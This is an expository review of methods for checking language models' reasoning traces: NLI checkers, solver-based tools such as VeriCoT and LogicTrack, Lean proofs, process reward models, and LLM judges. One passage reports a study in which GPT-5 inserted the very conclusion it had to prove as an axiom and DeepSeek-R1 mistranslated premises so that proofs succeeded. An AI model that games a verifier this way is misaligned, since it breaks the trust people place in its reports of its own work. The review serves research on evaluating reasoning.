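In 2024, Jacovi and colleagues used their REVEAL dataset to test how well automatic checkers could determine whether a Wikipedia paragraph fully supported a reasoning step, and whether a step followed from the question and the earlier steps. They compared an NLI model with 11 billion parameters against general language models given worked examples in the prompt.

Their measure was macro-F1. For each label, precision is the share of the checker's uses of the label that are right, and recall is the share of the steps with that label that it finds. The two combine as follows:

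F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. About 80% of the steps in the logic task were correct, so a checker that called every step correct would be right about 80% of the time. On a scale of 0 to 100, its F1 would be 89 for correct steps and 0 for incorrect ones, giving a macro-F1 of only 44.

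| Checker | Does the source support the step? | Does the step follow from earlier ones? |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model (T5, 11 billion parameters) | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 65.2 | 59.4 |

The NLI model was the best checker on the first task and the worst on the second, where a coin toss would score about 45. The first task closely resembles its training because it involves one passage and one claim. The second can require arithmetic, unstated premises and several earlier steps at once. The NLI model tended to call steps incorrect, possibly because it treated ordinary omissions as gaps in the logic. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that training on simple factual claims does not carry over to complex logical structures.

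The prompted models tended to make the opposite error, accepting too many incorrect steps. Jacovi and colleagues report F1 scores of roughly 33 to 47 for them on incorrect steps. PaLM-2-L must have scored higher, because its average of 77.6 requires at least 55 on incorrect steps even with a perfect score on correct ones. PaLM-2-L also did better on whole traces when a program combined its verdicts on separate steps (76.4) than when it gave a single verdict (61.9).

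All these language models are now old, but the weakness of NLI models on logic still matters because researchers continue to build scores on NLI models.

### Consistency scores that do not track correctness

Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, use a small NLI model to measure what they call local logical coherence. They split each trace into sentences and compare each sentence with the next:

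local coherence = 1 − (average share of neighbouring pairs labelled as contradictions)

This covers only part of coherence as defined earlier. It doesn't check whether everything a step relies on has already appeared, and it misses contradictions between non-adjacent sentences. A one-sentence trace automatically scores 1, so Trace E ("20 − 12 = 8") would get a perfect score even though its only fault is incoherence.

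Şenol and colleagues tested seven models on 975 questions from four datasets. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, had the highest coherence (0.860) and the lowest accuracy (42.6%). DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest coherence (0.759) and the second-highest accuracy (71.9%). Across the 28 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was −0.083. With so few data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.435 to 0.291, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible.

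Şenol and colleagues take the lack of correlation with accuracy as a sign that the score adds new information, though they note that it detects local contradictions and not whether an argument is valid. But a random score would also be uncorrelated with accuracy, and some of their results suggest that the NLI model often labels consistent sentences as contradictory. On the GSM8K arithmetic problems, DeepSeek-V3 answered 90.4% of questions correctly with a coherence of 0.680, which means that on average 32% of its neighbouring sentences were labelled as contradicting each other. It is more likely that the classifier mislabels arithmetic than that the model contradicted itself this often and still got nine out of ten answers right.

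Consistency scores can also be so high that they hardly distinguish one trace from another. Researchers translated the steps of 250 GSM8K traces from five reasoning models into equations by hand, then used a solver to check whether all the equations in each trace could be true together. Average consistency was about 0.95 or higher for every model, but 18 of the 245 traces with a testable final answer did not entail that answer. A set of equations is consistent if any values satisfy it, so a trace can omit the decisive calculation and still pass. A solver can also check whether the equations entail the answer, which is a more demanding test.

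### How a solver checks a step

To use a solver, someone must first translate the trace into a formal language, usually first-order logic. This language has names for individual things, predicates for their properties and relations, and symbols such as ∀ ("for every"), → ("if … then") and ¬ ("not"). A set of formulas is satisfiable if all of them can be true in the same situation. The solver searches for such a situation or proves that none exists.

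To test for entailment, the program adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and uses the solver to check whether the combined set is unsatisfiable. If it is, the conclusion follows from the premises.

Take the premises "Every whale is a mammal", "Every mammal is warm-blooded" and "Moby is a whale":

1. ∀x (Whale(x) → Mammal(x))
2. ∀x (Mammal(x) → WarmBlooded(x))
3. Whale(moby)

Suppose a trace first concludes that Moby is a mammal. To check this step, the program adds ¬Mammal(moby). Formula 1 applies to everything, including Moby, so together with formula 3 it gives Mammal(moby). This contradicts ¬Mammal(moby), so the set is unsatisfiable and the step is valid. The program then adds Mammal(moby) to the premises.

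The second step concludes that Moby is warm-blooded, so the program adds ¬WarmBlooded(moby). Formula 2 and the result of the first step give WarmBlooded(moby), which contradicts the added formula, so this step is also valid.

A second query, with the conclusion itself in place of its negation, separates claims that the premises contradict from claims that they merely fail to support:

| Claim | Premises plus negated claim | Premises plus claim | Result |
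|---|---|---|---|
| Moby is warm-blooded | unsatisfiable | satisfiable | entailed |
| Moby is a fish | satisfiable | satisfiable | neither |
| Moby is not warm-blooded | satisfiable | unsatisfiable | contradicted |

In the second row, people would know that no mammal is a fish, but the solver has only the three premises, which don't include that fact. Unstated premises are therefore still a problem. However, the solver can use any number of premises at once, and solvers such as Z3 also handle arithmetic. Given a price of £3 and a quantity of 4, Z3 would prove that a total of £14 is impossible.

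The method fails if the premises contradict each other. Suppose a translation error adds "No whale is a mammal". The premises are then unsatisfiable on their own, so every conclusion passes the test, including "Moby is a bicycle" and "Moby is not a bicycle". A careful checker therefore first tests whether the premises alone are satisfiable. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, found contradictory premises in seven problems from FOLIO, a standard set of logic questions, after language models had proved the same conclusions both true and false.

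### VeriCoT

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, apply solver checks to traces written in ordinary language. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translates each step into logic, and Z3 compares the step with everything accepted so far:

1. If the accepted statements contradict the step, VeriCoT reports a contradiction.
2. If they entail it, the step passes.
3. If they do neither, the language model looks for extra premises in the question, the supplied documents or common sense. VeriCoT discards any that conflict with the accepted statements and tests the step again. If the step still doesn't follow, VeriCoT reports it as ungrounded.

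Steps that the language model can't express in the solver's language count as untranslatable.

In VeriCoT's main example, children qualify for benefits under a document's rules if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his father, Bob. One step in the trace is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. VeriCoT supplies the missing rule about age and year of birth, so the step passes and a reader can see the rule it depends on.

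Feng and colleagues mistakenly say that VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction if the trace had put Charlie's age at "at most 15". Their rule sets only an upper limit of 18, and a 10-year-old would satisfy both statements, so the solver would find the claim neither entailed nor contradicted. To refute it, VeriCoT would also need a lower limit, such as the fact that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 during 2023.

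Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on ProofWriter (questions about small sets of facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SARA (questions about tax law). The last column of the table below is calculated from their other figures.

| Dataset | Traces that passed (%) | Right answers, all traces (%) | Right answers, passing traces (%) | Right answers, failing traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
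| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 75.8 | 94.1 | 61 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 81.4 | 84.3 | 80 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 80.0 | 87.0 | 79 |

The claim that a pass strongly predicts a right answer holds on ProofWriter, where the questions are already close to formal logic. It is much weaker on BioASQ, where traces that passed were right only about four percentage points more often than traces that failed. A failure is also weak evidence of bad reasoning on BioASQ and SARA, since most traces failed and about four-fifths of those still had the right answer.

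These figures compare VeriCoT's verdicts with final answers, so they don't show how many faulty traces pass. If VeriCoT passed a trace that reached the right answer through a bad step, that would count as a correct verdict. Human labels for the steps would be a better standard.

The results do show how much reasoning depends on unstated premises. When Feng and colleagues turned off the search for extra premises, the share of traces that passed fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. (This version also used a somewhat different check, which may account for part of the drop.)

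But supplying premises creates a new risk, because a false premise can make a bad step pass. To reduce this risk, VeriCoT can have a language model judge the premises. The judge rated 84% to 93% of the commonsense premises as acceptable, depending on the dataset, and 87% to 96% of the premises drawn from the question or documents as grounded in those sources. The solver checks the logic exactly, but the premises it starts from still depend on a language model's judgement.

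Feng and colleagues also showed the model VeriCoT's error reports and asked it to revise its traces. On ProofWriter, the share of traces that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. Accuracy rose slightly on the other two datasets.

### LogicTrack

VeriCoT checks a trace after the model has finished it. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step as the model writes it and has the model rewrite any step that scores too low. Part of the score is for the premises. They must be satisfiable together, they must not come from the statement the model is trying to prove or refute, and any common knowledge among them must be acceptable. The rest of the score is for the inference. A step gets full marks if the solver proves it, none if the solver refutes it or can't parse the translation, and partial marks if the solver can neither prove nor refute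 it.

Before any rewriting, many steps failed verification even in traces with right answers. On ProntoQA, a set of puzzles about invented categories, Gemini 2.5 answered 99% of questions correctly, but 64.3% of its steps went unverified, compared with 18.9% for Mistral-7B, which answered only 68% correctly. Gemini probably didn't reason so much worse than Mistral on problems it nearly always solved. Its style of writing may be harder to translate into logic. The share of unverified steps is therefore a poor estimate of the share of invalid ones.

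Rewriting reduced the unverified share for most combinations of model and dataset, as expected, since the same check guided the rewriting. Its effect on accuracy varied. For GPT-4o-mini on ProofWriter, the unverified share fell from 37.5% to 23.8% and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 79.9%. On LogiQA, a reading and logic test, the model's unverified share fell further, from 46.3% to 16.1%, but its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 54.6%. Hu and colleagues are right that checking during generation can improve reasoning, but a larger share of verified steps doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

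### When the translation is wrong

A solver can certify an invalid step if the translation into logic is wrong. "Only members may vote" means that everyone who may vote is a member. If a language model translates it as "every member may vote", then "Ann is a member, so she may vote" passes, although Ann might be too young. Wrong translations can also make valid steps fail. Kim and colleagues list other common translation errors, such as "some" in place of "all", a missing premise, or a premise that the text doesn't contain.

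Kim and colleagues tested whether models mistranslate problems in ways that make a proof succeed. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated 303 logic problems into Lean, a formal language described below, and tried to prove or refute each conclusion. When the models wrote the translation and the proof together, the study found no systematic gaming. The models usually reported failure when they couldn't find a proof, even when the prompt included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

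The results changed when the models had to fix the translation before starting the proof. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added an axiom (a statement assumed without proof) during the proof stage, which a simple comparison of the two stages reveals. Kim and colleagues classified 105 of these additions, and in 59 of them the new axiom was the conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove.

DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, but it sometimes mistranslated premises at the start, and such a comparison can't reveal those errors. In one run where it wrote the translation and proof together, it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, then proved the wrong answer. The language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed the error. Their counts leave out any mistranslations that neither the judge nor their other checks caught.

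Several methods can catch some of these errors. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes using a solver to find the smallest group of formulas that conflict, which shows where to look for a mistake. Another method produces two translations of the same text and uses the solver to check whether they are equivalent. If they differ, the solver produces a case in which one is true and the other false, and a language model uses this case to choose between them. A third method translates the formula back into ordinary language and checks whether the meaning is unchanged. None of these methods is certain to catch a misreading repeated in both versions.

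*Sequent-Prover* (2026) also trains models to write better translations, using attempts that Z3 has run and discarding those that are malformed or vacuous. A vacuous translation passes without testing anything, for example because its premises contradict each other. This training made the models' use of the solver more reliable, but the solver still checks only the formulas, not whether they match the original text.

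### Proofs checked in Lean

Formal checking works best in mathematics, where definitions are precise and shared. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean accepts a proof only if every inference obeys the rules, whereas an NLI model estimates how likely a step is to follow.

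Many proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 come with a Lean version. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and about 45% of them included some Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Three papers, none of which had Lean code, were later retracted because of a sign error.

If Lean accepts a complete proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions. A complete proof adds no extra axioms and doesn't use the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a proof with a missing part. Xena recommends running some tests on AI-written code before relying on it, and noted in November that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's papers. Lean itself has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let an invalid proof through. Even so, Xena regards Lean code as an important signal of correctness.

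The guarantee applies to the formal statement, which may differ from the question. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, warn that a certificate from Lean "does not say that the statement means what you think it means". In Trace C, for example, Lean would accept a proof that 20 − 4 × 2 = 12, because this is true, but Maya's pens cost £3 each. Someone has to compare the formal statement, and any new definitions it uses, with the original question. This comparison is usually far less work than checking the proof. It is also easier in mathematics than in everyday reasoning, where a model has to invent its predicates for each problem and has no standard library to constrain them, as Kim and colleagues point out.

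Even when the statement is right, a Lean proof may not verify the argument that the model wrote in words. Lean would accept that 20 − 4 × 3 = 8, which confirms the answer in trace B, although both calculations in that trace are wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, therefore distinguish finding any formal proof of a correctly translated theorem from translating the written argument itself, including its definitions and intermediate results, without changing the meaning. Finding a formal proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct, because the AI system may have repaired or replaced parts of it to satisfy Lean.

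They apply this distinction to OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The mismatch doesn't undermine the formal theorem, but it means that Lean's check can't be used to grade the written reasoning.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, is in general even harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve. This worst-case result rules out a method that always translates correctly, but it does not show how often current systems mistranslate ordinary papers.

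## Language models as judges of reasoning

A language model can check a reasoning trace in ordinary prose, whereas a solver needs the trace translated into logic. Researchers use two main kinds of learned checker. A process reward model is trained on a large set of labelled steps to give each step a numerical score. An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that follows instructions in a prompt. Lee and Hockenmaier describe judges that assess a whole trace, look for its first false step, or assess one step in light of the question and the earlier steps. Some judges also apply a rubric that lists several qualities and explains how to score each one.

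### How process reward models learn

The labels used to train a process reward model determine what it measures. For PRM800K, a dataset from 2023, people marked individual steps in a model's solutions to competition problems as good, neutral or bad. A model trained on these labels learns to recognise valid steps. According to *StepWiser* (2025), this training worked much better than training on final answers alone for picking the best of several solutions. But labelling every step by hand is generally infeasible for larger and more varied datasets.

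A cheaper method needs only an answer key. It labels steps by a measure of utility described earlier: how often a model that continues from the step reaches the right answer. As *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains, researchers call this model the completer and each of its attempts a rollout:

step score = rollouts that reach the right answer ÷ all rollouts from that step

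Since the score ignores validity, an invalid step can do well on it. Suppose a completer starts eight times from "4 × 3 = 14", the first step of trace B. Six times it subtracts correctly and answers £6. Once it corrects the total, and once it makes trace B's second mistake, 20 − 14 = 8. Both of these completions reach the right answer, £8, so the step scores 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 even though its multiplication is wrong.

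*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses a more generous rule, which counts a partial solution as correct if any rollout from it succeeds, so 4 × 3 = 14 passes. The paper acknowledges that false positives can occur but disregards them. The rule does allow a quick search for the first error. The program tests the middle of the solution, moves to the later half if a rollout succeeds and to the earlier half if none does, and repeats. A 16-step solution needs about four tests instead of 16.

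Rollouts can also mislabel a valid step as wrong if the completer is too weak to finish the problem. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, add that labels made with one completer may not suit steps that other models write. They expect the labels to be worst on hard problems, where correct answers often follow from faulty steps.

Tests support these objections. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) trained checkers on human labels, labels from an LLM judge and rollout labels, and tested how well they found errors. The checker trained on human labels did best even though it had the least data, while the one trained on rollout labels had the most data and did worst. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the strongest checker was again trained with extensive step-level supervision, and a checker trained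 on automatically generated pseudo-labels did very badly.

### ProcessBench and its successors

Most of these comparisons use ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from school arithmetic to Olympiad mathematics. The checker must identify the first false step or report that there is none. In one solution, the model has to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. It correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then wrongly states that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The two sides have opposite signs, so the checker should identify that step.

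Zheng and colleagues had up to five annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics label each solution, and accepted a label only if three of them agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the annotators couldn't agree, so the remaining errors are probably clearer than usual.

The benchmark's score is called F1, but it combines different quantities from the F1 used for REVEAL:

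F1 = 2 × E × C ÷ (E + C)

E is the share of faulty solutions in which the checker correctly locates the error, and C is the share of sound solutions that it passes. A checker that passes everything has E = 0, so it scores 0. Pandit and colleagues use the same formula for Hard2Verify, their set of Olympiad-level solutions, so the two columns below report scores for the same task on different material.

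| Checker | Kind | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | process reward model, rollout labels | 31.5 | – |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | process reward model | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | process reward model, human labels | 56.5 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | judge | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | judge | 61.9 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | process reward model | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| o1-mini | judge | 87.9 | – |
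| Gemini 2.5 Pro | judge | – | 52.5 |
| GPT-5 | judge | – | 69.7 |

On ProcessBench in 2024, the best judges beat every process reward model, and the gap grew as the problems got harder. The score of Math-Shepherd, a process reward model, fell from 47.9 on school arithmetic to 23.8 on Omni-MATH, while the score of o1-mini, used as a judge, fell only from 93.2 to 82.4.

Hard2Verify is much harder, partly because stronger models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) wrote its solutions and partly because its marking is strict. Weak checkers tended to approve nearly every solution. Llama-3.3-70B's scores imply that it passed about 98% of the sound solutions but located the error in only about 1% of the faulty ones. GPT-5 scored 89.5 at judging whether a solution contained any error, but only 69.7 at finding the first one.

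The ProcessBench scores published in 2026 are little help in assessing the newest judges. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) reports a score of 75.8 for a new process reward model. It describes this as a gain of 5.4 points over strong baselines, but GenPRM-7B scored 74.3 in the same comparison. The larger Qwen model in the table had already reached 78.3 by 2025, and o1-mini, from 2024, is still well ahead of all three. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), which collects published results, lists GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 under Hard2Verify but has no ProcessBench scores for them. ProcessBench now seems to be used mainly to compare small open checkers.

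GPRM's design is still informative because the checker reads the steps that follow the one it is judging. It named the wrong step in 37.6% of cases without these later steps and in 15.7% with them. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to detours that a checker mistakes for errors unless it sees later steps use and confirm them. GPRM also scored 74.6 on PRMBench, compared with 66.8 for GPT-4o. PRMBench uses errors that a language model planted in correct solutions, so its scores may overstate checkers' ability, as planted errors did for ROSCOE.

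A more recent judge, Gemini 3.1, did well on another artificial test in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026). It classified 94.1% of steps correctly and found the first unsupported step in 82.5% of 100 synthetic traces. The gap between these figures is no larger than simple arithmetic would predict, although the paper takes it as confirmation that finding the first error is a different skill from classifying steps. To find an error at step five, a checker has to classify five steps in a row correctly. At 94.1% per step, with independent mistakes, it would do so only about 74% of the time.

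### Whether a checker transfers between criteria

Developers often use one checker for several criteria. Lee and Hockenmaier used published results to examine whether checkers that do well on one criterion also do well on another. On PRMBench, checkers that scored higher at detecting contradictions (validity) also scored higher at detecting missing prerequisites (coherence). On REVEAL, scores for validity and groundedness were only weakly correlated.

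To see how validity relates to utility, Lee and Hockenmaier compared checkers' ProcessBench scores with how well they picked solutions with right answers. Differences in one score accounted for 69% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.69). However, checkers trained on rollouts were clearly worse at finding invalid steps than checkers trained from the same base model on validity labels. Training only on examples that did well on both criteria produced a strong checker, and Lee and Hockenmaier conclude that the two kinds of label complement each other.

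The best evidence here comes from comparing checkers that share a base model. Correlations across different checkers are harder to interpret, because a more capable model tends to do better on everything, whether or not skill at one criterion carries over to the other.

The weak result for groundedness also seems to depend on a single checker. Across the five overall REVEAL scores in the previous section, the correlation between the two tasks is 0.08. The correlation rises to 0.68 without the NLI model, which was best at one task and worst at the other. Four checkers are too few to be sure, but the performance of prompted language models may transfer between these criteria better than the survey suggests.

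### A rubric with four dimensions

Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, use a rubric to compare models whose accuracy is similar. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, sees the question, the model's response, the reference answer and the rubric. It rates each trace from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- Faithfulness: the reasoning is consistent, follows logical rules and stays on the problem.
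- Coherence: the steps follow one another smoothly and in a clear order.
- Utility: each step helps to solve the problem, and the calculations are correct.
- Factuality: the claims are accurate and grounded in the problem.

"Faithfulness" here is closest to validity, since the judge sees only text. "Utility" also covers part of validity, because it includes correct calculation.

The score for a trace is the average of the four ratings after rescaling each one to run from 0 to 1:

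trace score = average of (rating − 1) ÷ 4

In one trace, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning was asked how many pages a day someone reads if a 249-page book takes three days. It correctly calculated 249 ÷ 3 = 83, then repeated sentences about producing its final answer for about 8,600 characters. The judge gave the trace 2 for faithfulness, 1 for coherence, 1 for utility and 5 for factuality, so its overall score is (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.31.

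The Filtered Reasoning Score (FRS) averages the scores of only a model's most confident traces, because deployed systems often select outputs by confidence. Each model writes 16 traces per problem. A trace's confidence is the average probability of the least likely 10% of its tokens. Pathak and colleagues rank all of a model's traces on a benchmark by confidence, keep the top 10%, and have the judge score a random sample of 50.

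In a test of nine open models on six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B fell from first place by accuracy to seventh by FRS, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from eighth to second. Two models with 63.6% accuracy on MATH-500 had FRS values of 94.0 and 77.5 out of 100.

Filtering by confidence had a large effect on some models. Phi-4-Reasoning averaged 81.5 over the more confident half of its traces but 69.7 over the most confident 10%. Repeated text is easy to predict, so traces that end in a loop receive high confidence scores.

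Given all the traces on the mathematical benchmarks, Math-Shepherd ranked Phi-4-Reasoning first, whereas FRS ranked it eighth on the same benchmarks. Pathak and colleagues attribute the difference to repeated steps, each of which is valid on its own. Math-Shepherd's training on rollouts may also contribute. Once a trace has stated the right answer, nearly any continuation will end in that answer, so this training does little to penalise repetition.

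### Three dimensions or one impression

Pathak and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 among faithfulness, coherence and utility, but only 0.35 to 0.61 between these three and factuality. They conclude that the rubric measures two things, logical quality and grounding. The first three ratings may also correlate because they all reflect a single overall assessment of the trace by the judge.

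The correlations can't distinguish these explanations because they compare averages for 54 combinations of model and benchmark, which hide differences between individual traces. A weak model probably makes more mistakes of every kind, so its three averages would all be low even if the judge perfectly distinguished the three criteria in each trace. The definitions also overlap. The rubric deducts marks for unjustified logical leaps under faithfulness and for missing connecting logic under coherence, and these are often the same fault.

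The trace about the book gives some support to each view. The judge rated it 2 for faithfulness although its calculation was right. That rating might reflect a general penalty for the repetition, but the rubric also penalises straying from the problem. The judge rated the same trace 5 for factuality, so it wasn't applying one impression to all four ratings.

A direct test would use traces that each have only one fault. Trace E leaves out a step but calculates correctly, so it should lose marks for coherence but few for utility. If all three ratings fell by the same amount, the judge would probably be scoring an overall impression. Asking for each rating in a separate prompt would also help, since the judge currently gives all four in one reply.

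Whatever the cause, the three ratings overlap, so high scores on all three aren't independent pieces of evidence. The average counts each rating separately, which gives the broad quality they share about three times the weight of grounding. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone produces almost the same order as the full score (a correlation of 0.994).

### Judges with and without the reference answer

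Many judges, including FRS's, see the reference answer. *ExComm* (2026) gives its critic a full reference solution to make its criticism more accurate. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* examines whether such help makes a judge better at checking reasoning or just lets it check the conclusion.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 237 traces, 130 were clean, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but contained an error. Eight language models then acted as judges, looking for the first false step under several conditions:

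- Blind: the judge sees only the question and the trace.
- Hint: it also sees the reference answer, described as an unverified proposal.
- Certified: the prompt describes the reference answer as known to be correct, and warns that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.
- Revise: the judge sees its own blind verdict and then the certified answer, and may change its mind.

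The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty traces a judge flags and the share of clean traces it passes. A judge that flags every trace, or none, scores 0.5. The table shows averages over the eight judges.

| Measure | Blind | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty traces flagged | 0.619 | 0.836 |
| Clean traces passed | 0.655 | 0.757 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
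| First false step named exactly | 0.261 | 0.379 |

Judges appear to do much better when given the certified answer, and even the unverified hint raised their balanced accuracy to 0.712. But a program that ignored the reasoning and flagged every trace with a wrong answer would score 0.888. It would catch 83 of the 107 faulty traces and pass all the clean ones, and would miss every faulty trace that reached a right answer.

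Giving judges the certified answer helped mainly on traces with a wrong final answer, which can be flagged just by comparing answers. The share of these traces that judges flagged rose by 0.299. On the 24 traces with a right answer but an error in the reasoning, the share flagged fell by 0.083 (95% confidence interval for the change: −0.196 to +0.030). There is therefore no evidence that the answer helped judges find these errors, though the sample is too small to establish that it hurt. Qwen3-32B was little better than chance without the certified answer, but with it flagged 96.2% of wrong-answer traces, almost as many as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (98.8%).

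The revise condition produced the same pattern. After seeing the certified answer, judges flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the right-answer traces whose errors they had missed.

These comparisons involve different traces, and the errors in right-answer traces may be harder to find. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment that changed only the certified answer. It used seven judges and excluded Kimi K3, whose settings made it unsuitable.

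For 82 of the wrong-answer traces, the prompt certified the trace's wrong answer as correct. The share of traces that judges flagged was 0.659 lower than when the prompt certified the correct answer, and 0.389 lower than when they saw no answer. In 177 cases, a judge had identified the exact first false step without seeing an answer. Judges passed only two of these cases when the prompt certified the correct answer, but 98 when it certified the wrong one.

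For 50 reasoning traces that the reference labels count as sound, the prompt presented another model's wrong answer to the same question as correct. The share of traces that the judge flagged as flawed rose by 58 percentage points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the judge reported an error in a specific step of the reasoning rather than in the conclusion.

Stronger judges also flagged far fewer traces when the certificate matched a trace's wrong answer. Fable 5 flagged 19.2% of these traces, down from 83.3% when blind, and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 26.8%, down from 84.1%.

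The experiment shows that when the prompt calls an answer correct, the judge's score reflects a check of the answer as well as the argument. It can be reasonable for the judge to trust that answer, because learning that a derivation's result is right gives some reason to doubt an apparent mistake in it. The same problem arises without deliberate tampering when a model repeats one of the benchmark's own reference answers that, as noted earlier, are wrong.

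### What this implies for rubrics

These results suggest that showing FRS's judge the answer makes it rate traces lower than their reasoning deserves when they end in a wrong answer, and higher when they end in a right one. If so, FRS partly measures accuracy on confident traces. This is an inference from a different task, judges and prompt. Pathak and colleagues varied the judge and the confidence measure, but they don't report a version that hides the answer from the judge.

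Some of their results limit how strong the effect can be. Phi-4-Reasoning had the highest accuracy on its most confident traces (79.3%) but ranked sixth by FRS, so the judge wasn't just grading the final answers. Across all nine models, the correlation between this accuracy and FRS is about 0.84, but it falls to about 0.27 without Gemma-7B, which did very badly on both.

However, the faults that the judge penalised in the published examples are easy to see. They include loops of repeated text and a response that contains two different values for the same quantity and an admission of confusion. The physics experiment raises doubts about whether a judge can detect a subtler fault, a false step in a fluent derivation that reaches the right answer. A reasoning score would be most useful as a supplement to accuracy in such cases.

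Agreement with people can't show how much a judge relies on the reference answer, since the human annotators in Pathak and colleagues' study saw that answer too. ProcessBench's annotators also had reference solutions, because they became hesitant without them. If people rely on a given answer as judges do, a judge could agree with them closely and miss the same errors. For FRS, the direct test would be to rerun the judge with the answer hidden, then with a wrong answer in its place.

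### The case for judges

Judges are attractive mainly because they are cheap and fast. Pathak and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rate 13,500 traces for about $12, or less than a tenth of a cent per trace. Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours of human work for 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step. A judge can also apply one rubric to many subjects, whereas good process reward models exist mainly for mathematics. It can also point to a particular step and give a reason, which a person can then check.

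The best judges also agree with experts fairly well. On the physics traces, without the answer, Fable 5 flagged 72.6% of the faulty traces and passed 96.1% of the clean ones. This amounts to agreeing with the reference labels on about 85% of traces, close to the 85.9% agreement between pairs of people in that study's annotation pilot. (The pilot used other traces, and the researchers had accidentally consulted Fable 5 on about three of the labels.)

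Performance varies greatly between judges, however. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of traces. It caught nearly every faulty one, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.525.

The evidence for GPT-4o-mini is weaker. Its ratings were within one point of a human annotator's in 78% of 2,000 comparisons, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Two people rating at random from 1 to 5 would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, so the 78% is less impressive than it looks. Only one person rated each trace, so there is no measure of how well people agree on this rubric.

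Judges may also favour traces from their own family of models. In the physics study, neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Fable 5 consistently did so, but the comparison could have detected only a large effect, a difference of about 0.2 in the share of errors flagged. As a precaution, models in the solution-hacking study never voted on their own solutions.

### Safeguards

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* recommends testing every judge without the answer, reporting results separately for traces with right and wrong answers, and reporting whether the judge located the error. Another easy check is to change only the certified answer. If this often changes the judge's verdict on the same trace, the judge depends heavily on the answer.

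When judges gave a verdict before seeing the answer and could revise it afterwards, they named the exact first false step in 41.8% of faulty traces, the highest share in the study. But seeing the answer also led them to withdraw some correct objections to traces with right answers, so an evaluator should keep both verdicts.

Using a second judge from another company can reveal whether results depend on the choice of judge. Pathak and colleagues tested whether FRS predicts how much better a model's most confident trace is than a random one. The correlation was 0.49 when GPT-4o-mini scored both the predictor and the outcome, and 0.37 when Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the outcome. Part of the original correlation probably came from using the same judge for both. Both judges saw the same kind of input, so this check can't detect a bias that the input creates.

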